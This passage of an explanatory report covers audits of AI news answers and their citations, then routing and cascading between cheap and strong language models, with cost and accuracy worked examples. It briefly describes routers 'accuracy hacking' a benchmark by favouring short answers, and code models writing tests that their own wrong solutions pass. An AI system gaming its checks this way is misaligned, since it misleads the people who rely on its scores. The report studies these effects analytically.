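| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The four assistants were almost equally accurate, with significant accuracy issues in 18–22% of their answers, so Gemini's poor overall result comes from its sourcing. The prompts may have contributed. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use DW sources where possible", and Gemini often wrote phrases like "according to CBC News" without linking to CBC. The graders found wrong or uncheckable claims of this kind in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The EBU also suspects that the instruction triggered them. Users who ask plain questions might see fewer such claims, though 42% of Gemini's answers also lacked any link to a specific page.

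Some citations had no connection to the answer. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but referred to only three. One of the other six was a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. In another answer, Perplexity noted that the Georgian site 1tv.ge had no information on whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, then concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, he had not. A company's assistant makes the same mistake if it tells an employee that the company has no policy because a search didn't find one.

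Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes, including altered wording and quotes that seem invented. Automatically comparing the quotes with the cited pages would have caught many of these problems.

The graders had a stake in the results, because they work for publishers whose content the assistants use, and the EBU wants publishers to have more control over that use. This may have made them stricter about what counts as "significant", but it can't explain the plainest errors. For example, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis as the current pope in late May 2025, after he had died and Leo XIV had succeeded him.

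The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's own sample with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237. That drop is too large to be due to chance, but the drop in accuracy issues, from 31% to 25%, could be due to chance. The two rounds are also not fully comparable because the first used paid versions of some products.

Later tests suggest that the problem persists. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026) reports that Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research organisation, repeated the EBU's test and presented similar results in January 2026. Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots every day for a month for the day's five biggest Québec stories, with a link for each. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports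 that only 311 of the 839 links led to an actual article, and only 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary. The matching articles made up 17% of all the links, though one person did all the grading.

### Correctness and source support in Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are generated answers that appear above its ordinary search results. At the request of the New York Times, a start-up called Oumi scored whether the answers were correct and, separately, whether their sources supported them. Oumi ran 4,326 questions from SimpleQA in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded to Gemini 3. The first two rows below come from the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article. The third row is calculated from the first two.

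| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers whose links didn't fully support them | 37% | 56% |
| Correct and fully supported, as a share of all overviews | 54% | 40% |

The overviews became more accurate but harder to verify from their own links. Oumi reports 39% for the last figure, which matches the calculation apart from rounding.

An answer may link to poor sources, or it may contradict a good one. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. One of its three links led to a Facebook post with no opening date, another to a travel blog with inexact information, and the last to a Wikipedia page that gave both years. In another case, Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

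Oumi counts an overview as supported only if the cited text supports every claim in it, including details that nobody asked about. The cited text supported 67% of individual claims. If an overview made three claims and each had an independent 67% chance of support, the overview would have only a 30% chance of passing. Longer overviews will therefore do worse even if their individual claims are just as well sourced, and some of the change since October might come from length.

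Oumi also checked each claim only against the fragments of text that the links pointed to, so it may have missed support further down the page. The graders were AI models, one of them Oumi's own product, so the company stood to gain from the publicity. Its staff checked a small sample by hand, including 25 accurate overviews, and found few errors in the grading of support.

A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people really search for. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's own corrected version are within about 3% of each other. This answers the complaint about errors but not the one about realistic searches. Errors in SimpleQA's answers also have little bearing on the finding about links, since they can't affect whether a web page supports a claim.

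Google has a better case against the Times article's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. The article applies the 9% error rate to more than 5 trillion searches a year, which assumes that every search produces an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question. In a test by the UK think tank IPPR, only 61 of 100 news queries produced an overview (Tobitt, 2026, *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*).

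IPPR's study also found that a publisher's visibility varied widely between products. The BBC accounted for 41% of the news links in AI Overviews but didn't appear in Gemini or ChatGPT. Publishers could block Gemini without losing their place in Google's search results, but at the time they couldn't do the same with AI Overviews. A source may therefore be missing because its publisher blocked the product rather than because its reporting is poor.

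### Why the error rates differ so much

The audits' headline rates run from 9% to 83%, mostly because they measured different things.

| Audit | Graders | What counted as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oumi, correctness | AI model | Wrong answer to a short factual question | 9% |
| EBU, accuracy | Journalists | Significant factual or quotation error | 20% |
| EBU, overall | Journalists | Any significant issue, including missing context | 45% |
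| Columbia Journalism Review | Researchers | Wrong identification of an excerpt's source | Over 60% |
| Oumi, correctness and support | AI models | Wrong answer, or any claim without support | 61% |
| Roy, in Futurism | One professor | Link that didn't lead to an article matching the summary | 83% |

Suppose the company's assistant correctly answers "25 days" but links to the sick-leave policy. The answer would count as right under Oumi's correctness score but as a failure under its combined score, and an EBU grader would probably mark a significant sourcing issue.

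The results also depend on which questions are asked. Excluding sourcing problems, the EBU's graders found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" Oumi also found a 9% error rate for short factual questions.

*Where Does Legal AI Fail?* (Kim and Lee, 2025) cites a much-quoted finding by Magesh and colleagues that even legal tools described as "hallucination-free" hallucinated in one of six answers. Magesh and colleagues count misrepresenting a supplied document as hallucination, as well as inventing a precedent or making a false statement, so their rate of about 17% isn't comparable with Oumi's 9%. The errors also differ in how much harm they do, since filing an invented precedent will hurt a lawyer more than getting the wrong year for a museum will hurt someone else.

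The rankings of individual products are out of date. The EBU tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and Gemini with 2.5 Flash, and the Tow Center tested a beta version of Grok 3. OpenAI, Google and xAI have released newer models since. Newer audits seem to find fewer plain factual errors and more subtle problems. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that get the facts right but fail on context and judgement, in ways that can make conspiracy theories seem legitimate. Checking only the citations would miss that kind of failure, because each sentence may have a good source.

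### What readers do with citations

A citation lets people check an answer, but most probably don't. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to Reeves's *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (2026). The true share could be lower, because people may overstate how often they check.

Citing a familiar source can make an answer more convincing even if nobody opens the link. Columbia Journalism Review quotes the BBC's warning that audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand like the BBC, even when the answer is wrong. A survey described by Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, also links trust in AI answers to the news brands they cite. Errors may also harm the cited publisher. In BBC research reported by the EBU, 42% of UK adults said they would trust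 a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

Surveys record what people say they do, so an experiment that showed people the same wrong answer with and without links would be better evidence of how much citations increase their trust in it.

The company can make checking easier by showing the supporting sentence beside the answer, with the document's title, section heading and date. An employee who sees "Staff handbook, 2023" above the figure of 22 days has a fair chance of spotting the problem without clicking.

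## Choosing a model for each question: routers and cascades

The cheaper of the company's two models costs $1 per 1,000 questions and gets 80% of them right. The stronger one costs $10 per 1,000 and gets 90% right. Sending every question to the stronger model would give 100 more right answers per 1,000 for an extra $9, or 9 cents each. But both models are almost certain to get a one-line lookup right, such as how much annual leave full-time staff get, so paying the extra 0.9 cents for the stronger model would rarely improve the answer. Routers and cascades are meant to use the stronger model only for questions where it would change the answer.

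### The routing rule

For each model *m*, a router estimates the quality *q* of the answer the model would give and the cost *c* of getting it. It then picks the model with the highest value of

$$q_m-\lambda\,c_m$$

Quality can be any score, but here it is the probability that the answer is right. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) and *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) both use this rule.

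The constant λ (lambda) is the minimum gain in quality required for each extra dollar spent. If the company would pay up to 10 cents to turn a wrong answer into a right one, each extra dollar must produce at least ten more right answers, so λ is 10. The strong model costs $0.009 more per question, so to be worth using, it must be at least 10 × 0.009 = 0.09, or nine percentage points, more likely to be right.

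Suppose the router estimates that the cheap model has a 97% chance of getting the full-time leave question right and the strong model 98%. Their scores are 0.96 and 0.88, so the question goes to the cheap model. For the question about the employee who dropped from five days a week to three, the estimates are 55% and 85%. The scores are 0.54 and 0.75, so the question goes to the strong model. If λ were 40, the cheap model would get both questions, and if λ were 0, cost wouldn't affect the choice.

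A company that has a budget rather than a price in mind can find λ by applying the rule to past questions and adjusting λ until the average cost matches the budget. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that no other way of routing gives higher average estimated quality for the same money. The reason is easy to see with two models. Each upgrade from the cheap model to the strong one has a price and an expected gain. The best use of a limited budget is to buy the upgrades with the most gain per dollar until the money runs out, and λ is the gain per dollar of the last upgrade bought.

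When two models tie, the router chooses between them at random, in whatever proportion uses up the budget. Always picking the cheaper one may leave part of the budget unspent, and always picking the other may exceed it. In an example from the same paper, two models cost 0.9 and 1 per question, λ is 1, and their estimated qualities on general questions are 0.8 and 0.9, so both score −0.1. The router sends 70% of the general questions to the cheaper model.

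The proof is about estimated quality. If the estimates are wrong, the rule will faithfully maximise the wrong thing.

### How routers estimate quality

The most direct method is to train a small model to predict which of the candidates will answer a question correctly. To get the training data, the developer runs a large set of questions through every candidate and marks the answers. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) is a Microsoft router for requests that require a model to call software tools. Its developers ran about 122,000 examples through eight models and used most of them to train a classifier with 66 million weights. For each new request, the classifier estimates each model's probability of being right, and the router picks the cheapest model with a probability of at least 50%. If there is none, it picks the model with the highest probability.

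That rule is cruder than *q* − λ*c*. It picks a model with a 51% chance of being right over one with a 95% chance that costs slightly more. But Switchcraft does measure cost carefully, using each model's actual bills on the training requests. List prices can mislead because some models write much longer outputs than others. GPT-5-mini has lower list prices than Kimi-K2.5 for both input and output, but it cost slightly more per request.

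Ordinary usage logs are cheaper to collect than a full set of marked answers, but they record only the answer from the model that received each question. If the strong model has mostly received hard questions, it will look worse than it is. Moslem and Kelleher describe a method that corrects for this selection bias. They also describe routers that keep learning from users' feedback after launch.

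Other routers learn from human preferences. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) started with 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers to the same question. Few votes compared any particular pair of models, so the researchers sorted the models into ten tiers by their scores and treated the top two tiers as "strong" and the third as "weak". Their routers estimate the probability that a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's and call the strong model if that probability reaches a threshold, so raising the threshold saves money by calling the strong model less often.

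Votes like these are plentiful and cover open-ended requests that have no single right answer. But a visitor may prefer the better written of two correct answers, and the company has no reason to pay extra for better writing. The votes may also come from questions unlike those the router will handle. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, routers trained only on votes did about as well as choosing at random. Adding about 1,500 exam questions with known answers, less than 2% of the training data, clearly improved them. This is encouraging for the company because it could mark a similar number of its own staff's questions.

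A nearest-neighbour router needs no training. It turns each new question into an embedding, finds the most similar past questions, and averages each model's recorded results on them. If the cheap model got 12 of the 20 nearest questions right and the strong model got 17, their estimated accuracies are 60% and 85%. The router needs marked answers from every model, but adding a model only means running it on the stored questions. Li found that this method matched or beat more elaborate routers, and *The Routing Plateau* (2026) also found no clear advantage for trained ones.

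The method works if similar questions are about equally hard. That could be a problem for the company, because "How much leave do I get?" and "How much leave do I have left after changing my hours in July?" share a topic and most of their words but may not be equally hard. Cluster methods make the same assumption. They sort past questions into groups once and record each model's error rate and cost for each group, so the router only has to match a new question with the nearest group.

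The company can also write rules by topic, for example that questions about dismissal go to the strong model. Arch-Router, one of the systems in Moslem and Kelleher's survey, lets users write such rules in ordinary language, and a model with 1.5 billion weights matches each request to a rule. Users don't need any marked answers and can change a rule without retraining the router. But a rule only reflects what someone believes about the models, so a difficult question about expenses will go to the cheap model if that person decided that expenses are easy. Unlike a predictor of correctness, topic rules can take account of how much harm a wrong answer would do. A wrong answer about dismissal does more harm than one about parking, even if both are equally likely.

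### How a cascade checks an answer

When a cascade's check rejects the cheap model's answer, the strong model usually starts again from scratch, though some cascades can also decline.

The simplest check is to ask the cheap model how confident it is, but in some tests its answer is useless. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems*, measured how well various signals predict whether a small model will be right. They used AUROC, which is how often a signal ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 50%.

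| Signal | Familiar kinds of question | New kinds of question |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 50% | 50% |
| Agreement in meaning among several answers | 57% | 55% |
| Classifier that reads the model's internal activity | 69% | 65% |

The classifier is Wu and colleagues' own method, and it needs access to the model's internals. It uses the model's activity from before it generates an answer, so it can also serve in a router.

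Self-checks do better in other work, and how they are done seems to matter. The system can ask the model whether its answer is correct and use the probability that the model assigns to "yes", instead of asking it for a number. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) does this for free-form answers, and uses about 300 marked examples to adjust the raw probability so that it better matches how often answers are correct.

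Some models are also much better than others at spotting their own mistakes. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, found that Llama 3.1 405B was worse than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B at hard maths questions, but made a much better first model in a cascade because it was better at spotting its own mistakes. Llama 3.1 405B also marked all the answers in the experiment, which may have biased the results in its favour, though Zellinger and Thomson think the effect is small because the marker could see the correct answer. A company choosing its cheap model should therefore consider how well it can catch that model's errors, as well as how many the model makes.

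A system can check for agreement by running the same question through the cheap model several times. If four answers are 25 days and one is 22, the system might accept 25. Five answers cost five times as much as one, which here is already half the price of an answer from the strong model. The check also misses any error that the model makes every time. If the retriever has found only the superseded handbook, all five answers will probably be 22.

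A separate verifier is a second model that reads the question and the answer, like the scoring model in *FrugalGPT*. It needs marked examples of the cheap model's answers. Some fields have better checks than any model's score. For programming, Moslem and Kelleher describe a cascade that runs each solution against tests and escalates if too few pass. Because the models also write the tests, a model that misinterprets the task may write tests that its wrong solution passes.

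### A worked example

Suppose the company puts its 1,000 questions through a cascade. The cheap model gets 800 right and 200 wrong. The check escalates 400 questions to the strong model, including 150 that the cheap model got wrong. The strong model corrects two-thirds of those 150 errors. It also gets 96% of the other 250 questions right, which the cheap model had already answered correctly, and gets the rest wrong.

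| Route | Right at the end | Wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Check accepted the cheap model's answer | 550 | 50 |
| Check escalated an error | 100 | 50 |
| Check escalated a right answer | 240 | 10 |
| Total | 890 | 110 |

The cheap model's answers cost $1, and the strong model's 400 answers cost $4. The cascade therefore gets 89% right for $5.

A fairer baseline for this result than the cheap model's 80% is a random mix, because some of the improvement comes just from spending more. A random mix sends questions to the two models at random, in the proportion that gives the same total cost. For $5, the company can send four-ninths of its questions to the strong model and the rest to the cheap one, which would give an accuracy of 80% plus four-ninths of the ten-point gap, or 84.4%. The other 4.6 points come from the check. A router or cascade that doesn't beat its random mix adds complexity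 without any benefit.

Zellinger and Thomson give a formula that shows what the check contributes. Write *d* for the share of questions that the cascade escalates, and *e* for each model's error rate on all questions:

$$e_{\text{cascade}}=(1-d)\,e_{\text{cheap}}+d\,e_{\text{strong}}-\text{Cov}(D,E_{\text{cheap}})+\text{Cov}(D,E_{\text{strong}})$$

*D* is 1 if the cascade escalates a question and 0 if not, and each *E* is 1 if that model would get the question wrong. The first two terms are the error rate if the system escalated 40% of the questions at random, which is 12% + 4% = 16%. (This is slightly worse than the random mix, because the cascade pays the cheap model even for questions that it escalates.)

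The covariances measure how far the escalated questions differ from a random selection. A random 400 would include 80 of the cheap model's errors, but the 400 escalated by the check include 150, which lowers the error rate by 7 points. The strong model also does worse on these questions, getting 60 wrong compared with 40 in a random 400, which raises the error rate by 2 points. The cascade's error rate is therefore 16 − 7 + 2 = 11%. Zellinger and Thomson say that in practice the last term is much smaller than the one before it, so the first covariance alone is a good guide to how well a cascade will work. In this example, ignoring the last term would understate the error rate by two points.

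Of the 11 points of remaining error, 5 are wrong answers that the check accepted, 5 are errors that the strong model failed to correct, and 1 comes from right answers that the strong model replaced with wrong ones. A perfect strong model would not remove the first 5 points, because it never receives those questions. A stricter check would catch more of these wrong answers, but it would also send more right answers to the strong model. The company already spends $2.50 of its $5 on sending the strong model questions that the cheap model answered correctly.

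### Routing again after each answer

Dekoninck and colleagues treat a cascade as the routing rule applied repeatedly. After each answer, the system revises its estimates and compares stopping with running more models. It scores each option as estimated quality minus λ times total cost. In their example, two models cost 0.5 and 1, with estimated qualities of 0.5 and 0.8. The first model's answer is long and has a confidence of only 30%, so the system lowers the qualities to 0.3 and 0.6 and raises the costs to 1 and 2. With λ at 0.1, stopping scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and running both models scores 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the system calls the second model. With λ at 1, the scores are −0.7 and −2.4, so it stops.

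An ordinary cascade compares the cheap model's score with a fixed threshold and ignores how likely the strong model is to do better on that question. It therefore keeps calling the strong model, at extra cost, on questions that neither model can answer. The repeated rule avoids this, at least if the system also has a decent estimate of how well the strong model will do.

The same idea lets a system try the models in any order, which the paper calls cascade routing. The system can go straight to the strong model if a question looks hard, and can still try the cheap one afterwards if the strong model's answer looks bad. Dekoninck and colleagues rate a series of answers by its best one, which assumes that the system can tell which is best. In the company's cascade, the strong model's answer always replaces the cheap one's, and in ten cases a wrong answer replaced a right one.

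If a question's wording already shows how hard it is, a router avoids the cost and delay of getting an answer from a cheaper model and then discarding it. A cascade is worthwhile only if seeing that answer gives a much better estimate of the question's difficulty. When neither the estimate made before seeing the answer nor the one made after was good, cascade routing beat the other methods by at most 1.2%.

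### What a wrong answer costs

Suppose the company had set a target of at most 11% errors. The cascade meets it for half the price of the strong model, but the target doesn't account for what a wrong answer costs the company. Whether the cascade saves money overall depends on that cost, which the table adds to the models' fees for 1,000 questions.

| System | Wrong answers | Model fees | Total if an error costs 2 cents | 20 cents | $2 |
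|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 200 | $1 | $5.00 | $41 | $401 |
| Cascade | 110 | $5 | $7.20 | $27 | $225 |
| Strong model | 100 | $10 | $12.00 | $30 | $210 |

The cheap model is the best choice if an error costs less than about 4.4 cents, the cascade if it costs between that and 50 cents, and the strong model if it costs more. At $30 an hour, 50 cents pays for one minute of an employee's time, and sorting out a mistake about leave will nearly always take longer than that.

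Zellinger and Thomson recommend pricing errors, delays and declined questions in this way. For medical diagnosis, they estimate that a malpractice suit costs about $500,000 and that roughly one error in 1,500 leads to a suit, so each error costs the doctor about $333 on average. This figure leaves out the harm to patients who never sue.

They then compared three cascades on hard maths questions against Qwen3 235B, the second model in each cascade, working alone. If delays cost nothing, the single model generally did better once an error cost more than 10 cents. If a minute's delay cost 50 cents, that threshold rose to $10, because the first models in the cascades were faster. The cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B was the exception, and stayed ahead in most settings even at $10,000 per error. So a cascade with a good enough check can outperform its second model alone even when errors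 are expensive, but this result comes from 250 test questions in one subject, and the models may have seen similar questions in training.

The penalty for wrong answers can go directly into the routing rule. With the scoring used earlier for abstention, in which a wrong answer loses *k* points, the score of a model *m* that has a probability *p* of being right is

$$p_m-k(1-p_m)-\lambda\,c_m=(k+1)\,p_m-k-\lambda\,c_m$$

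The router picks the model with the highest score, or declines if every score is below zero. Any difference in accuracy between the models counts *k* + 1 times as much as under the original rule. With λ at 10 and *k* at 4, the strong model needs an accuracy lead of only 1.8 percentage points instead of 9.

The full-time leave question still goes to the cheap model, since the strong model is only one point better on it. The strong model has an 85% chance of answering the question about changed hours correctly, which gives a score of 0.15, so the system still answers it. If that chance were 80%, the score would be −0.10 and the system should decline to answer, which the original rule didn't allow.

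### Declining before the strong model answers

A cascade can let only its last model decline to answer, or it can let the cheap model decline too, which Zellinger and colleagues call early abstention. In this design, the cheap model has two confidence thresholds. The system accepts its answer above the higher threshold, declines below the lower one, and escalates the question in between. This can save money because the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so when the cheap model has very low confidence, the strong model may well decline too.

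The thresholds come from minimising a loss over marked examples:

$$\text{loss}=P(\text{wrong answer given})+\lambda_c\times\text{average cost}+\lambda_a\times P(\text{declined})$$

A company that minds declined questions more sets a higher λ<sub>a</sub>, which lowers the thresholds for declining.

Zellinger and colleagues compared this design with cascades in which only the last model could decline, on six benchmarks ranging from school maths to summarising news. Early abstention cut costs by 13.0% on average and errors by 5.0%, but raised the share of declined questions by 4.1%. The overall loss fell by 2.2%, and on some benchmarks it didn't fall at all. Most of the gains came where cost mattered a lot and declining did little harm.

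For the company's cascade, suppose the check gives its lowest scores to 60 of the 400 escalated questions, and that the strong model would get half of them right. If the system declines all 60, it ends up with 860 right answers, 80 wrong ones and 60 declined. It pays $4.40 instead of $5. With *k* at 4, its score before model fees rises from 0.45 to 0.54, compared with 0.50 for the strong model answering everything. (The strong model could also be allowed to decline, of course, and might then come out ahead again.)

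Declining those 60 questions also loses 30 right answers. Some of the 60 will be among the 100 questions that the policy documents don't cover, where a second model is unlikely to help. Others may be like the one about changed hours, which is hard for the cheap model but which the strong model can answer. Before turning early abstention on, the company should run the strong model on a sample of the questions it would decline. With *k* at 4, declining is better only if the strong model gets fewer than about 80% of them right.

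## How well routers choose

A router can save money without giving fewer correct answers only if it can tell which questions need the strong model. Most routers that researchers have tested aren't very good at this. In one recent test of commercial products, none did better than choosing at random between two good models.

### Benchmarks for comparing routers

RouterBench, which Hu and colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt to compare routers on equal terms. It stored over 405,000 answers from 11 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so that developers could test a router without paying to run every model. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) point out that none of the trained routers in the RouterBench study beat a random mix of models at the same cost.

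In *RouterArena*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 routers on 8,400 questions in 44 categories based on the Dewey Decimal system, which libraries use to classify books. A question counted as hard if at most 4 of 42 models answered it correctly, and as easy if at least 20 did. The table shows five of the 12 routers.

| Router | Cost per 1,000 questions | Accuracy | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
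| GPT-5 | $14.02 | 74.0% | 95.1% | 68.6% | 27.5% |
| Azure | $0.54 | 68.1% | 93.3% | 59.5% | 17.9% |
| Not Diamond | $9.34 | 68.0% | 92.5% | 61.9% | 15.1% |
| MIRT-BERT | $0.15 | 66.9% | 95.9% | 56.8% | 7.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour (RouterBench) | $4.27 | 58.7% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 4.5% |

MIRT-BERT, an open-source router, came within about a point of two commercial products at a fraction of their cost. But each router had its own set of models to choose from, so the ranking depends as much on which models were available as on how well each router chose. The GPT-5 entry also seems to be a single model rather than ChatGPT's router, because Lu and colleagues list the same 74.0% for GPT-5 among their 42 individual models.

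Most of the routers tested had about the same cost and accuracy as the most accurate model in their own set, which suggests that they relied on it too heavily. Two routers, CARROT and vLLM's Semantic Router, did better, costing roughly 35% less than the most accurate model in their sets and losing under 2% of the accuracy.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, gave nearly all the routers the same models to choose from. They used 20 small models with about 7 billion weights each and 13 flagship models. They report over 400,000 graded answers, though their own table adds up to about 391,000. With the small models, the leading routers were nearly tied and did about as well as a simple rule that sends every question in a dataset to the model that is most accurate on that dataset.

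With the flagship models, the best routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, or matched its accuracy at up to 31.7% lower cost. The gain in accuracy is good evidence of skill, because choosing between models at random can't be more accurate than always using the best one. Other routers never matched GPT-5. OpenRouter's commercial router was 24.7% less accurate, although it chose from a different set of models.

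Avengers-Pro, which groups similar questions and picks a model for each group, performed best. Several of the benchmark's authors also developed it. In *The Routing Plateau*, which used other benchmarks, it scored about 0.2 points below the leading method and slightly below a plain nearest-neighbour router.

### Why so many routers tie

*The Routing Plateau* compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The top five methods on each benchmark were only 0.22 percentage points apart on average. The best routers scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below an oracle router, a hypothetical router that always picks a model that answers correctly, if there is one.

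Routers with nearly equal scores often made different choices. Two good routers could disagree on up to 70% of questions, but the number that only the first got right was roughly equal to the number that only the second got right.

The paper's explanation is that routers learn which models are good overall, but not which ones will succeed on a particular question. This matters most on questions that only a few models can answer, which made up 8.5–43% of each benchmark but accounted for 53–81% of the gap to the oracle router. Li and colleagues found the same weakness using their router benchmark. On 410 questions that at most three of the 20 small models answered correctly, two of the better routers were right 24.6% and 23.2% of the time. Choosing at random would have been right at most 15% of the time, so these routers had learned only a little about which model to choose.

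More training data and a larger embedding model helped only a little. *The Routing Plateau* increased the training set from about 23,000 questions to 302,000, used a larger embedding model and trained it specifically for routing. Eight routers improved by 1.24 points on average but remained 13.27 points below the oracle. A nearest-neighbour router with the extra data and the larger embedding model, but without the routing-specific training, matched their average.

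The wording of a question may not contain enough information to predict which model will get it right. The researchers suggest letting the router see part of a model's attempt, which would make the router more like a cascade.

### Commercial routers against a random mix

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues at Fastino Labs tested six commercial routers in 14 settings. They used 800 questions from eight categories, including coding, maths, office work and tool use. For each question, they recorded which model the router picked, then ran that model themselves and graded the answer.

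The main baseline was a random mix of Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 that cost the same as the router. The table shows how many percentage points each router's accuracy was above or below that of this mix and of a second mix of two GPT-5.6 models.

| Router | Settings | Gap to Gemini and Claude mix | Gap to GPT-5.6 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | 1 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
| Nadir | 2 | −1.8 to −1.4 | −0.1 to +0.4 |
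| OpenRouter | 6 | −8.8 to −2.0 | −6.1 to −1.0 |
| Azure | 2 | −8.4 to −2.2 | −5.1 to −1.3 |
| Not Diamond | 2 | −8.8 to −4.1 | −6.0 to −1.6 |
| Orca | 1 | −10.5 | −8.0 |

No setting beat the Gemini and Claude mix. The vLLM router came within the margin of error of that mix, but the researchers had fitted it to 2,508 training questions from the same sources as the test questions.

The Gemini and Claude mix is a hard baseline for some of these products to match. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August, less than two weeks before the test, and some routers didn't offer it yet. When Wang and colleagues instead compared each router with a mix of models available at its last update, five settings matched the mix within the margin of error and the other nine still did worse. The researchers also seem to have picked the Gemini and Claude models after seeing how all 26 models in the study performed,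 which gives the baseline some benefit of hindsight.

Comparing accuracy at equal cost can understate how much money a router wastes. Nadir's two-model setting scored 81.1% at about $120 per 1,000 questions, while the Gemini and Claude mix scored 81.2% at $10.

These products don't all choose models by the same criterion. OpenRouter's router sends a question to the models its users called most often for that kind of task in the past week, so it selects for popularity rather than predicted accuracy. The vLLM router selects only for accuracy and doesn't take cost into account.

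### Difficulty and the value of escalating

Wang and colleagues identify four patterns in the routers' choices: ignoring difficulty, avoiding long answers, routing by topic and choosing from too many models. They argue that the usual way of scoring routers, by accuracy and cost, rewards the first three.

The routers responded little to a question's difficulty, measured by the share of the 26 models that failed it. Azure's quality setting responded most, but when it sent two questions of unequal difficulty to models of unequal ability, the harder question went to the more capable model only about 59% of the time.

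The usual scoring gives routers little reason to send the very hardest questions to the strong model, because both models will probably fail. The gain from escalating is largest at middling difficulty, which follows from a standard formula for test results called the Rasch model. A model with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $d$ correctly with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-d)}}$$

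The gain from escalating is the strong model's probability minus the cheap model's, $p_s-p_c$. As $d$ rises, both probabilities fall, each at a rate of $p(1-p)$. That rate is highest when $p$ is one-half. On easy questions, the cheap model's probability is closer to one-half, so it falls faster and the gap widens. On very hard questions, the strong model's probability falls faster and the gap narrows. The gap is widest where the two rates are equal:

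$$p_s(1-p_s)=p_c(1-p_c)$$

Since the strong model has the higher probability, this requires $p_s=1-p_c$, which happens when $d=(\theta_s+\theta_c)/2$, halfway between the two abilities. With abilities of 0 and 2, the peak is at a difficulty of 1:

| Difficulty | Cheap model | Strong model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 98% | 10 points |
| 1 | 27% | 73% | 46 points |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 10 points |

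The effect was much the same on real questions. Wang and colleagues paired Opus 5 with a far weaker model, gpt-oss-20b, and sent a fifth of the questions to Opus 5. Accuracy was 6.3 points higher when they sent the second-hardest fifth than when they sent the hardest fifth.

A router that gets the most right answers for its budget should therefore leave some of the hardest questions to the cheap model, so a weak link between difficulty and model choice doesn't prove that a router is bad. With the same two models, a router that was given every question's difficulty and always sent the hardest ones to the expensive model first scored 1.9 to 6.4 points lower than a random mix, depending on the budget.

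Wang and colleagues propose changing the scoring so that routers get credit for sending hard questions to the strong model, even those that no model can answer. They argue that users would want the better model to try, but acknowledge that this is a judgement and make the change optional. The company paying for the models might reasonably disagree, since the strong model costs more and would still get these questions wrong.

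### Short answers, topics and too many models

Model providers charge by the amount of text a model writes, so sending a question to the strong model costs less if the answer is short. If the strong model would raise the chance of a right answer by 20 percentage points on either of two questions, a router that maximizes right answers per dollar will send it the question with the shorter answer. Questions with long answers tended to be harder, but in five of the 14 settings the router tended to send them to cheaper models.

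In the test with gpt-oss-20b and Opus 5, escalating the fifth of questions with the shortest answers gave 59.5% accuracy for about $1 per 1,000 questions. Escalating the hardest fifth was 1.6 points more accurate but cost nearly 70 times as much. Wang and colleagues call favoring short answers "accuracy hacking" and propose charging every answer at its model's average cost. But the company pays for each answer's actual length, so the saving is real. Favoring short answers would be a problem if the questions with long answers mattered more. For example, the question about changed hours may matter more to an employee than a one-line lookup.

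Most routers also chose largely by topic. Every router's choices except Orca's depended strongly on which benchmark a question came from, and within a benchmark, most routers were not clearly more likely to send harder questions to better models. Such a router might send all the company's questions about leave to the strong model because the leave questions in its training data were hard. Looking up the full-time entitlement would then cost as much as working out the answer to the changed-hours question. A router trained on a different mix of questions would choose differently.

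The fourth pattern is giving routers too many models to choose from. Orca's router used 96 models on the 800 questions, although very few models offer the best accuracy for their price. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96% less. Even when each question's difficulty was known perfectly, choosing between two models was never more than one point worse than choosing among more.

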